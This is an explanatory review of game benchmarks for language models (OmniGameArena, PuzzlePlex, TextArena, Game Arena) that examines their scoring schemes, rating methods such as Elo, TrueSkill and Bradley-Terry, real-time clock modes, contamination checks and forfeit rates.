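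The *OmniGameArena* dataset card describes versus play as relative, with one agent's gain being the other's loss. The health formula does not have this property, since both agents can score 1 or both can score close to 0. Scoring the difference in health between the two cores, as 0.5 + (own health − opponent's health) / 2, would restore it. Two passive agents would get 0.5 each, and the two agents' scores would always add up to 1. An agent's score would still depend on its opponent.

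In MidlineClash, by contrast, the progress scale understates performance. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten of their matches, with scores such as 8–0 and 11–1, yet the average progress score over both players was only 0.121. Even if GPT-5.5 had scored every point, its own average would have been 0.242. It therefore got less than a quarter of full marks for winning every match against a strong opponent, while two idle agents in CrystalGuard would get full marks.

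Ranking players by the amount they win and by their number of wins can give different results, even over a very large number of games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker tournament in which ten models each played about 180,000 hands. Grok 4 came third by chips won per hand but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won many chips from a few weak players, especially GPT-5 mini.

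OmniGameArena reports its main versus results in one table per game, with Player 1 in the rows, Player 2 in the columns and the win rate in each cell. The project's leaderboard averages only the solo games. Lin and colleagues give no single score for all twelve games, which is sensible because averaging the progress scores would mix how well an agent plays with how aggressive its opponents happened to be.

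### Results

GPT-5.5 led four of the seven solo games, including ObstacleRun2D, LastStand and SoloCraft. Claude Opus 4.6 won CueChase, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won MonsterShoot with a score of 0.710, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.464. Claude Opus 4.6 beat its successor, Opus 4.7, in five of the seven games. Neither Qwen3.5 model reached 0.15 in any game. The specialised networks scored close to zero in most games, which suggests that their training on existing games transferred poorly to new ones.

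Scores vary widely between episodes. One average of 0.720 has a standard deviation of 0.370, so five episodes are enough to tell agents apart only when their average scores differ a lot.

In SkyDuel and CrystalGuard, the win rates broadly follow the solo ranking. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat nearly every opponent, and the Qwen3.5 models lost nearly every match.

The cooperative scores are low. GPT-5.5 led SharedFloor with 0.368 and HandoffRun with 0.184, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.336 and 0.136. Lin and colleagues conclude that models are still poor at coordinating with each other. They may well be right, but the scores support that conclusion only if two good players could get much closer to 1. Slow or clumsy individual play might also explain the low scores. BattleAgentBench dealt with this by testing each model's driving alone before putting it in a team.

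### An upset and a cycle

Results in MidlineClash do not follow the solo ranking. Kimi K2.5 won all five of its matches as Player 1 against Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude was the stronger solo player. Lin and colleagues call the game non-transitive.

Kimi's win over Claude in MidlineClash shows that a ranking from solo games can fail to predict a head-to-head result. It does not show that results are non-transitive, which would require a cycle in which a third agent lost to Claude and beat Kimi. Elo can represent Kimi's win by rating Kimi above Claude in MidlineClash, but it cannot represent a cycle.

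The two problems can also occur together. *Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (2026) analyses a game in which two players with different boards follow the same dice rolls and race to finish. Board C beats board D, D beats E, and E beats C. These probabilities are calculated, so small samples cannot explain the cycle. Board E also has the worst average finishing time when played alone, 12.39 compared with 11.31 for C, yet it finishes before C 49.5% of the time and after it 42.1% of the time. This is possible because a race counts only who finishes first, so a board that is usually a little faster but occasionally very slow can win most races despite having a worse average.

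Small samples can also produce cycles that are not real. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models over 31,472 games of Werewolf, but when they repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 of those games, they found about two cycles per sample. Kimi's five wins could also be due to chance. If two players were evenly matched, a given one would win all five games about 3% of the time, and the MidlineClash table covers dozens of pairings.

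A real clash of styles is equally possible, and the poker tournament has a likely example based on 20,000 hands. GPT-5 mini finished last of the ten models by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini raised on nearly every hand when it was first to act, and Gemini 3 Pro gave up its forced bet to a raise more often than any other model, so constant raising worked well against it. GPT-5 mini also beat Gemini 3 Flash but lost to the other seven models. If Gemini 3 Pro had a winning record against any of those seven, the results would contain a cycle.

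### Paused and charged thinking time

*AutoPILOT* (2026) notes that most game agents and many benchmarks pause real-time games while the model thinks. Pausing makes it possible to test slow models but removes much of what makes these games difficult.

Lin and colleagues use two clock modes. Both pause the game while the model is working, so network delays do not affect the result.

- **Paused Decision Quality.** Thinking is free. The game carries out the action immediately, in the same position that the model saw.
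- **Latency-Controlled Real-Time.** The game first runs on for as long as the model spent thinking and only then carries out the action. If a model thinks for 16 seconds, as GPT-5.5 did on average in MidlineClash, its action arrives 16 seconds after the screenshot on which it was based.

The main results use the first mode. The second requires a reliable measure of the model's thinking time, excluding queues and network delays, which was available for only four models. The table gives these models' average scores, with thinking time not counted before the arrow and counted after it.

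| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastStand | 0.147 → 0.248 | 0.144 → 0.154 | 0.416 → 0.324 | 0.148 → 0.253 |
| MonsterShoot | 0.362 → 0.180 | 0.166 → 0.116 | 0.464 → 0.056 | 0.326 → 0.138 |
| SoloCraft | 0.228 → 0.080 | 0.124 → 0.072 | 0.252 → 0.052 | 0.084 → 0.040 |
| SharedFloor | 0.152 → 0.048 | 0.148 → 0.028 | 0.368 → 0.048 | 0.068 → 0.024 |

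When thinking time counted against the clock, GPT-5.5 fell from first to last of the four models in MonsterShoot, which requires aiming at moving targets. In SoloCraft and SharedFloor, the clock mainly reduces the number of actions that fit into an episode. GPT-5.5 made 43 actions per episode of SoloCraft when thinking time did not count and only 8 when it did. Its score per action hardly changed (0.0059 and 0.0065), so it played about as well but ran out of time.

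In LastStand, two models did better when the game penalized them for thinking. The best strategy is mostly to stand still, and an agent that acts less often has fewer chances to step into a hole. But the gains are about as large as the variation between episodes, so they may be partly luck.

Counting response time had a milder effect on versus games. In MidlineClash, GPT-5.5's record against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from ten wins out of ten to five wins, three losses and two draws. GPT-5.5 was by far the slowest of the four models but still had the highest average win rate as Player 1. Lin and colleagues explain that both sides face the same delay, which leaves fewer moves for everyone and makes the scores closer. A slow model therefore also holds up its opponent. In a fully live match, a faster opponent could act several times while the slow model was thinking, so this mode probably overrates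 slow models.

Other suites keep the game running while the model responds. Pan and colleagues compared the language model GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that only chooses among listed actions and takes about half a second. With the game paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types. With the game running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since none of the 13 models they tested averaged more than 16.62. In a smaller test, Park and colleagues stopped pausing Orak's StarCraft II matches against the Easy bot. Only GPT-4o kept its perfect record, although GPT-4o-mini responded faster.

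A live clock also measures the speed of the company's servers, which can change from one day to the next. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, therefore added a clock that runs on tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. It advances one second for every 64 tokens, so a reply of 640 tokens takes ten seconds whatever the hardware. They tested models on 50 web and game tasks, with these success rates at high reasoning effort:

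| Model | Game or page paused | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Most of the loss remains under the token clock, so the problem is not only slow servers but also that these models use too many tokens before they act. More reasoning effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared when the game paused during reasoning, but it had mixed effects when the game kept running. Human volunteers, who responded every 0.87 seconds on average, succeeded in 72.0% of the live game tasks, compared with 31.7% for the best agent.

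### Whether models already know the games

Lin and colleagues wrote new games partly because a model may have read walkthroughs of the old ones. To check this, they showed a model screenshots and asked it to identify the game. It recognised none of the twelve new games but between 67% and 100% of the games in three older suites, including Orak and *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which has six well-known titles such as Tetris and Super Mario Bros.

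Recognising a game does not necessarily help a model play it. *lmgame-Bench* tests this more directly in two ways. The first test asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros in order. A few did moderately well, but they were not consistently the best players. The second used Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose full script fans have posted online. Models whose output was closer to the fan transcripts also scored higher in the game, but this link disappeared after the benchmark's developers masked names, paraphrased the text and required models to reason through their answers. Memorised text therefore seems to have helped much more in a game made of dialogue than in one that depends on movement.

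In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), leading models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly but got fewer than 30% right on how to progress through two obscure fan-made Pokémon games. An agent playing those two games from the start did not obtain its first Pokémon in either. This failure fits the idea that earlier successes in Pokémon depended partly on memorised knowledge, though the agent's basic trouble with controls and navigation could also explain it.

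The screenshot test can show that a particular game is unfamiliar to a model, but not that the type of game is. In its advice for playing SharedFloor, Claude Opus 4.7 described the factory as a "kitchen-style game", apparently because the rules resemble those of Overcooked. A model trained on text about Overcooked has already learned that partners should split up the orders. The new games will also become more familiar over time, since anyone can download them.

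### Ten rounds of practice

Lin and colleagues also measured how much agents improve with practice. In each of ten rounds, an agent plays five episodes, then the same model studies the recordings and rewrites a short page of advice for itself. Four agents did this in LastStand and SharedFloor, then used their best page of advice in three altered versions of each game that they had not practised. The table shows the change in LastStand score from playing without advice.

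| Agent | Original game | New layout, same rules | Several tiles fall together | Falling tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.701 | +0.266 | −0.062 | +0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.641 | +0.279 | −0.168 | +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.620 | −0.097 | −0.266 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.540 | +0.292 | +0.422 | +0.012 |

All four improved greatly on the original game, but Opus 4.7 did worse with its advice than without it on every altered version. The advice from the Claude and Gemini models was to find a safe tile and stay there. This works when tiles fall one at a time but fails when a whole patch of floor disappears. GPT-5.5's advice was to move briefly and then look again, which suits both versions.

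The gains on the original game are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of ten noisy rounds. The two Claude models had lost between 0.40 and 0.52 of their best score by the final round. The altered versions are a fairer test because the agents chose their advice before playing them.

In SharedFloor, the advice helped all four models on all three altered versions, by 0.016 to 0.040. The alterations only moved the workbenches and parts, and most of the advice was about how to divide the work with a partner. Ashok and colleagues got similarly mixed results when an agent wrote guides from its own exploration of Game Boy games. The guides raised task completion by up to 22% in some games and lowered it by 30% in the worst case.

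## PuzzlePlex: turning puzzle results into matches

OmniGameArena reported solo and versus results separately because its progress scale did not suit contests. PuzzlePlex, a suite from October 2025, combines the two kinds of result into one number in two ways. One method averages win rates with puzzle scores. The other turns puzzle scores into matches and calculates Elo ratings from all the matches. The two methods rank different entrants first.

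### Fifteen puzzles

*PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains six solo puzzles and nine for two players. Some are deterministic, meaning a move always has the same result, and others are stochastic, with an element of chance such as drawing a coin from a bag.

| | Solo | Two-player |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, text only | 3 | 5 |
| Deterministic, text and image | 0 | 2 |
| Stochastic | 3 | 2 |

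TidyTower is a solo puzzle about a stack of cubes, each with a red, a yellow, a blue and a green side. The player must turn the cubes so that they all show the same colour at the front. Turning a cube also turns all the cubes above it, unless the player holds one of those still. *Tidy Towers*, the Communications of the ACM column that introduced the puzzle, gives an example with four cubes showing red, green, blue and green from bottom to top. Turning the second cube one step changes the colours to red, red, green and red. Turning the third cube alone then solves the puzzle.

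SudoKill is a two-player version of Sudoku. Players take turns writing a number on a shared board, and each must play in the same row or column as the opponent's last move if either has an empty cell. The first player to break a Sudoku rule loses, so a strong player tries to leave the opponent without a legal move.

Long and colleagues chose unfamiliar puzzles to reduce the chance that models had seen solutions. Their statement that no strategies are publicly available is slightly too strong. The magazine column prints an eight-move solution to a 14-cube tower, and Shasha's university course page *Sudokill* describes how a student's program won the 2008 class competition by searching several moves ahead.

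The suite also has a hand-written strategy for each puzzle, and together these compete as a twelfth entrant beside 11 language models. Some are strong, such as the exact method for TidyTower. Others are very simple. At the easy level, the strategies for four of the five text-only, deterministic two-player puzzles play random moves.

### How the games were run

In the main test, the model chooses each move itself. Each entrant plays ten instances of every solo puzzle at each level, easy and normal, with seeds 1 to 10. In the two-player puzzles, every pair of entrants plays five instances twice, swapping who goes first, for ten games per pair. In total, an entrant plays 60 solo episodes and 1,100 two-player games.

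Long and colleagues left the five stochastic puzzles out of this test because luck would have made the results too noisy unless they ran many more games than was feasible. They also reported the two image puzzles separately, since four of the models cannot read images. The main scores therefore cover eight of the 15 puzzles.

The stochastic puzzles appear in a second test, in which the model writes a program that then plays by itself. Each model wrote 32 programs per puzzle. Every program played the solo stochastic puzzles 100 times at each level and the two-player ones 50 times. This is much cheaper than interactive play because the model does not have to run again once the program exists. For the seven models that Long and colleagues paid to use, interactive play cost $903 and program writing cost $65.

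The programs the models wrote usually played worse than the models did directly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.64 on the easy solo puzzles when it answered them itself and 0.33 when it used its programs. The best of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32 programs for each puzzle averaged 0.74 across the suite, just above the 0.73 of the hand-written strategies, but those programs were selected after their scores were known.

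### Dividing by the best result

Two-player results need no rescaling. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and an entrant's score is its average over all its games.

Two of the three solo puzzles in the main test also give a score of 1 or 0. The third, OptimalTouring, asks for a one-day tour of tourist sites with limited opening hours, and the result is the total value of the sites visited. Long and colleagues divide each result by the best that any entrant achieved. Where a lower result is better, such as a count of moves, they divide the best result by the entrant's own.

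Suppose three entrants find tours worth 600, 450 and 150. Dividing by the best result gives them scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. If a new entrant then finds a tour worth 900, their scores drop to 0.67, 0.50 and 0.17, although none of the three has played again. Agentick avoids this by fixing its reference programs in advance. In PuzzlePlex, the hand-written strategy is scored like any other entrant and is not always a good one. On the easy tours it averaged 0.67, while o4-mini averaged 0.93.

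The overall normalised score is the plain average of 16 results, from three solo and five two-player puzzles, each at two levels. A puzzle score of 0.6 and a win rate of 0.6 count the same, although they measure different things.

### Turning a puzzle score into a win

To compute Elo ratings from solo puzzles, Long and colleagues compare every pair of entrants on each puzzle and count the higher normalised score as a win. Every entrant starts at 1000, and the step size K is 32.

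Suppose A, B and C all start with a rating of 1000 and score 0.92, 0.49 and 0.93 on the same tour. A beats B first. A's expected score is 0.5, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. A then loses to C, which is still at 1000. A's expected score is now 1 / (1 + 10^(−16/400)), or 0.523, so it loses 32 × 0.523 = 16.7 points and finishes at 999.3. A's win over B by 0.43 and its loss to C by 0.01 almost exactly cancel.

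The order of the matches also affects the ratings. If A loses to C first and then beats B, A finishes at 1000.7 instead of 999.3. This difference is tiny, but it grows over many matches between similar players. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the results into different orders. The ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the matches, but when the models were nearly equal, a single order could put the weaker one ahead, especially with a large step size. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders.

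Long and colleagues cite this work but don't mention averaging ratings over several match orders. By a rough calculation, reshuffling the 110 matches behind one PuzzlePlex rating would typically move it by about 40 points if the players were evenly matched. Fitting all the ratings at once removes the dependence on match order. *The Token Games* (2026) does this for duels in which models set and solve puzzles, and Plomecka and colleagues do it for their ten games.

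Counting only who won each match, and not by how much, can reverse a ranking. On the normal-level tours, the hand-written strategy averaged 0.49 and QwQ-32B, a small open model, averaged 0.46, but QwQ-32B has the higher Elo rating, 1110.3 to 1047.6. This can happen when an entrant does very well on a few instances and narrowly loses most of the others, although match order may also have contributed.

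Converting scores into matches can even create a cycle, whereas average scores always produce an order or a tie. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C on one instance, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the last. A then beats B on two of the three instances, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

### Ratings that depend on the field

A model's rating on a puzzle depends on the other players' results as well as its own. In TidyTower, the hand-written strategy solved every tower, and none of the 11 models solved any at the easy level. The strategy was rated 1481.3, and the models were all rated close to 956. Phi-4-multimodal also solved none of the easy instances of CountMaximalCocktails, in which the player counts safe combinations of drugs, but its rating there was about 200 points lower, at 758.9, because other models succeeded on that puzzle.

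The 1481 rating also depends on the number of games. A player who starts at 1000 and wins all 110 games, ten instances against each of the 11 rivals, reaches about 1480. With 20 instances, the same perfect play would have earned nearly 1600. An undefeated player's Elo rating has no upper limit, so it keeps rising until the matches stop.

Two-player win rates also depend on the opponents. On the normal two-player puzzles, the hand-written strategies averaged 0.60 in interactive play and 0.75 against model-written programs, probably because those programs were weaker opponents.

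Converting scores into matches still has an advantage when the original units have no sensible common scale. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used Elo to compare automated research systems on nine goals, including fewer model parameters, faster replies and less memory per request. Among the systems that ran on Claude Opus 5, the best reduced memory per request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1, and the next best reduced it to 58. Under PuzzlePlex's division rule, the runner-up would score 1/58, or 0.017, despite cutting memory by 99.8%.

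### Where the two rankings disagree

The table shows the eight leading entrants, with the 95% intervals that Long and colleagues report.

| Entrant | Normalised score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written strategies | 0.70 ± 0.15 | 1134.6 ± 126.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 1152.4 ± 63.2 |
| o4-mini | 0.59 ± 0.15 | 1140.9 ± 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 1106.2 ± 58.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 1100.1 ± 54.7 |
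| grok-3-mini | 0.49 ± 0.15 | 1044.6 ± 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 973.7 ± 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 1037.5 ± 53.1 |

The hand-written strategies rank first on normalised score but third on Elo, behind DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 also swap places between the two rankings. They are nearly tied on normalised score but 64 points apart on Elo.

The next table shows which puzzles account for the change at the top. It gives the hand-written strategies' lead over DeepSeek-R1 on each puzzle, with a minus sign where they trail.

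| | Solo (6 of the 16 results) | Two-player (10 of the 16) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Elo rating | +125 | −103 | −18 |

On both scales, the hand-written strategies are better at solo puzzles and worse at two-player ones. Their solo lead is much larger than their two-player deficit on the normalised scale. On Elo the two are about equal, and the hand-written strategies trail overall because there are more two-player results. If solo and two-player play had counted equally, the hand-written strategies would have led on Elo as well, by 1156 to 1145.

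The gaps change size because Elo stretches some differences more than others. On easy TidyTower, the hand-written strategy led DeepSeek-R1 by 1.00 on the normalised scale, the largest possible lead, and by 525 Elo points. On easy CardNim, where players use numbered cards to remove stones from a pile, DeepSeek-R1 led by only 0.61 on the normalised scale but by 557 Elo points.

PuzzlePlex's hand-written program for CardNim at the normal level probably has a fault. It uses dynamic programming, which should be able to calculate perfect play. CardNim has no draws, so a perfect player must win at least half of its games if the players hold equal cards and swap places. The program scored 0.25.

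The hand-written strategies lead on the normalised scale only because of TidyTower. Without that puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 would lead on both measures, 0.71 to 0.65 and 1181 to 1086. The models' zeros on TidyTower may also be a poor measure of their ability to solve it. When Long and colleagues left earlier messages out of the prompt in a side experiment, o4-mini solved every easy and normal tower, and GPT-4.1 solved all the easy ones and 90% of the normal ones. It is unclear why this helped, since the published statistics list TidyTower as taking a single turn, which leaves little history to remove. With those results in the main test, o4-mini's normalised score would rise from 0.59 to 0.71, just above the hand-written strategies.

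The intervals for the leaders overlap on both scales, so neither ranking establishes which is best. These intervals measure how much results vary from puzzle to puzzle, and give little indication of whether repeating the same test would produce the same scores. DeepSeek-R1's easy solo average covers only three puzzles and is published as 0.64 ± 1.38, a range that extends well beyond both ends of the scale. A different match order could account for much of the 18-point Elo gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the hand-written strategies.

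### Harder puzzles, same win rate

DeepSeek-R1's solo average falls from 0.64 at the easy level to 0.48 at the normal level, but its two-player average is 0.66 at both. QwQ-32B's solo average falls from 0.54 to 0.25, while its two-player average falls only from 0.69 to 0.68.

Averaged over all 12 entrants, the solo score drops from 0.37 to 0.31 on the harder boards, while the two-player score is 0.49 at both levels. The steady two-player score doesn't mean that the models cope better with difficulty when they have an opponent, because both players face the harder board and one of them still wins. If every model played twice as badly on the harder boards, the win rates could stay the same. A change in a model's win rate shows only whether it copes with the harder level better or worse than its rivals do.

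Converting solo scores into matches gives them the same weakness. Elo points gained by one entrant are lost by another, so the average solo rating is 1000 at both levels and the ratings don't show the overall drop in solo performance. An entrant's rating can still fall if its performance drops more than the average entrant's, as DeepSeek-R1's solo rating does, from 1147 to 1084.

The solo levels also differ in more than size. In CountMaximalCocktails, the easy level requires only the number of safe drug combinations to which no other drug can be safely added, while the normal level requires a full list of them. A model can guess a number correctly but is unlikely to guess a list, so part of the drop from easy to normal may come from the change in the type of answer required.

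A fixed opponent can reveal difficulty that a pool conceals, as long as it plays the same way at every level. PuzzlePlex has a fixed opponent for each puzzle, but that opponent is usually stronger at the normal level, for example because it uses search instead of random moves. Ten of the 11 models won less often against these opponents at the normal level, and QwQ-32B's win rate fell from 48% to 33%. The effect of harder boards cannot be separated from that of stronger opponents in these results.

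### Games lost by forfeit

In interactive play, a program checks the format of every reply. A model that fails to produce a readable move in five attempts loses the game, and a readable move that breaks the rules generally ends the game too. A win may therefore come from good play or from an opponent's forfeit.

Unreadable replies ended 44% of the games played by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 17% of those played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 5% or less for most other models. Gemini's ranking therefore depends partly on how well it follows one harness's format.

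Rule violations ended 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's games and 41% of Phi-4-multimodal's, the lowest and highest rates among the models. These figures overstate the number of blunders because in some puzzles a player may have no legal move left. In SudoKill, the player who makes an illegal move loses by definition, and Long and colleagues recorded a legal ending for only 12% of games. They recorded none in ExclusivityParticles, where players place points at least a minimum distance apart until someone has no room left. In the other three two-player puzzles, between 16% and 23% of games ended without a legal finish, which is probably closer to the true rate of forfeits.

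Many of the SudoKill losses seem to be blunders. When the harness listed the legal moves, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.30 to 0.60 at the easy level and from 0.10 to 0.70 at the normal level. Those scores are probably based on ten games per level, but a list of legal moves can't help a player who has none, so the gains must come from positions where GPT-4.1 had a legal move and missed it. o4-mini gained less, from 0.40 to 0.50 and from 0.20 to 0.40.

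The random players' results fit this explanation. On easy SudoKill, the hand-written random strategy scored 0.75, the same as the best language model. On easy MaxMaximalCocktails, in which players add harmful drug interactions to a chart until someone makes a forbidden addition, random play scored 0.83 and the best model scored 0.59. The random player probably chose only among legal moves, so it could win many games through its opponents' mistakes. A win rate of 0.75 against these opponents is therefore weak evidence of planning ahead.

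Whether forfeits should count depends on what the suite is meant to measure. A model that can't follow the rules is a poor agent, and real chess also penalizes illegal moves. But a suite meant to measure strategy should at least report how its games ended. PuzzlePlex reports this by model and by puzzle, though its win rates and Elo ratings count a win by forfeit the same as any other win.

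## TextArena and a ten-game leaderboard: ratings from play between models

PuzzlePlex rated 12 entrants in a single tournament. TextArena, a public platform that opened in January 2025, and the ten-game leaderboard on Google's Game Arena keep rating models as new ones come out. Their operators have to choose which matches to play, since playing every pairing soon becomes too expensive. They also have to keep the ratings comparable as the set of players changes.

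### TextArena's case for relative scores

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 74 text games. Sixteen, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, are for one player, 47, such as chess and Stratego, are for two, and 11, such as Diplomacy, are for larger groups. The paper lists about a quarter of the games as unfinished.

Guertler and colleagues expected people to run out of harder test questions to write. A relative score avoids this problem because enough matches will show which of two models is better, as long as they differ in ability. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, already ranks models by comparison. Games don't need human voters, who cost money and struggle to judge answers on subjects that the models know better than they do.

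Relative scores have no ceiling only while the game is hard enough. Frontier models already play tic-tac-toe, one of TextArena's games, almost perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. In Connect Four, a perfect player who moves first always wins, so two perfect players who took turns going first would stay even. Chess and negotiation leave far more room for improvement.

### TrueSkill

TextArena's ratings come from TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed to match players in online games. Unlike Elo, which keeps one number per player, TrueSkill keeps a mean μ, the current estimate of the player's skill, and σ, the uncertainty of that estimate. Every entrant starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. This starting estimate is very uncertain, since three σ on either side of the mean spans 0 to 50.

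Both numbers change after each match. For a two-player game without draws, with w for the winner and l for the loser, the update is:

- c² = 2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²
- t = (μ_w − μ_l) / c
- winner's new mean = μ_w + (σ_w² / c) × v(t)
- loser's new mean = μ_l − (σ_l² / c) × v(t)
- each player's new σ² = σ² × (1 − (σ² / c²) × v(t) × (v(t) + t))

β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game, and its usual value is 25/6. The function v(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area to the left of t. It is large after an upset and close to 0 when a strong favourite wins.

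When two new entrants play, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and σ falls to 7.2 for both. If a new entrant beats an established player with a mean of 25 and a σ of 1, the new entrant gains 5.4 points and the established player loses only 0.08. Elo with a single step size would move both by the same amount. Guertler and colleagues chose TrueSkill because it also handles teams and games with more than two players, and because it reached reliable ratings faster than Elo in their trials.

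All human players share one leaderboard entry, "Humanity". This makes comparing models with people convenient but imprecise, because results from beginners and experts change the same rating, and its uncertainty, σ, shrinks as if all the results came from one player of constant skill. If stronger players join the site, Humanity's rating rises and the models seem to have become worse relative to people.

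TextArena also turns ratings into skill profiles. Each game has up to five tags from a list of ten skills, such as bluffing, persuasion and spatial thinking, and each tag has a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag, much like SmartPlay's capability scores. Games without the tag don't count, which avoids the problem in SmartPlay, where a minimum weight of 1 made every game count toward every capability. The published chart rescales each skill separately, so it shows which of the models is best at bluffing but not whether any of them is good at it. A low score may also have little to do with the skill itself, because some reasoning models gave away their own cards or secret roles during play.

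### Whether the puzzles count

A TrueSkill update needs at least two players, but Sudoku has only one. Guertler and colleagues give no rule for turning solo scores into matches, whereas PuzzlePlex does. TextArena's ratings come from online play, which only 15 games supported in a status table published with version 0.6.0 of its software. Twelve of these were for two players and three for larger groups. None of the 16 single-player games supported online play, though most of the puzzles were available offline for testing and training. TextArena's collection is therefore mixed, but its leaderboard is purely competitive and at that time covered about a fifth of the games.

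IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* (2025) reports the standings after more than 100,000 games among 216 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with a rating of 29.6, followed by Qwen-Max with 28.1 and Gemini 2.0 with 27.5. Even if the ratings had no uncertainty (σ = 0), a 1.5-point lead would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet only about a 60% chance of beating Qwen-Max. All three models have since had several successors, so the order is now mostly of historical interest.

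The collection kept growing. Guertler (2025), in *textarena 0.7.4*, counted more than 100 games in October 2025. The project's updates from that summer include software for training models on the games by self-play. This is a good use for the games, but a model trained this way has already practised the games used to test it.

### Bradley-Terry ratings

Game Arena's leaderboard covers five board games with open information (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action), three games with hidden information (poker, bargaining and Dark Hex) and two team games (Word Association and Coin Game). Plomecka and colleagues rank 39 models on it with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ:

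P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose players A, B and C play 30 games per pair. The strengths that fit the results best are 4, 2 and 1:

| Pairing | Result | Prediction from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | 20–10 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | 24–6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

To find these strengths, a program sets them all to 1 and then repeatedly replaces each one with:

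new γᵢ = (i's total wins) / Σⱼ (games between i and j) / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over i's opponents. A has 44 wins, so its first new value is 44 / (30/2 + 30/2), which is 1.47. B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.53. After enough repetitions, the ratio of A to B to C settles at 4 to 2 to 1.

If A and C had never played each other, the other two results would still give the same strengths and the same prediction of 80%. A ranking can therefore leave out many of the possible matches, provided that results carry over in this way.

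Taking 400 × log₁₀ γ converts strengths to the Elo scale, giving these players ratings of 241, 120 and 0. The prediction formula is then identical to Elo's, but Elo adjusts ratings after every match, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

### Giving every game the same weight

By November 2026 the leaderboard held 147,015 matches, 29,932 of them in poker and 8,838 in chess. If every match counted equally, poker would supply a fifth of the evidence for the ratings and chess 6%, only because poker is noisier and needs more matches. Plomecka and colleagues therefore weight each match by 1 divided by the number of matches in its game. Each game then has a total weight of 1, and one chess match counts as much as 3.4 poker matches.

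The correction made little difference here. A fit without the weights reversed the order of 20 of the 741 pairs of models and kept the same top five.

The program estimates the uncertainty in the ratings with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of matches at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings. It does this 500 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each redraw keeps the number of matches the same for every game, pair of models and seating order. The intervals average 14 points in width and separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking.

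The table shows the top five models, with their combined ratings and their ranks in five of the games.

| Model | Combined rating (95% interval) | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Word Association | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416–432) | 1 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354–368) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349–364) | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
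| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306–321) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277–290) | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ratings by 63 points but came last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid and claim the squares they complete. It used 46,326 tokens per turn there, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have run into a limit, or it may just play the game badly. The combined ratings imply that it has a 60% chance of beating Claude Fable 5.2, but the Dots and Boxes ratings imply that Fable has a 99.5% chance of winning that game.

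The narrow intervals don't cover this kind of disagreement, because they reflect chance in the matches and treat the choice of games as fixed. The top of the table is still fairly robust, since the same four models took the first four places whichever single game Plomecka and colleagues left out. However, the first three have no poker results, because the poker data end on October 8, before those models entered.

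### Mirrored matches

In many games one seat is better than the other. In Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Luck also adds noise, since a poker player with better cards will usually win more chips.

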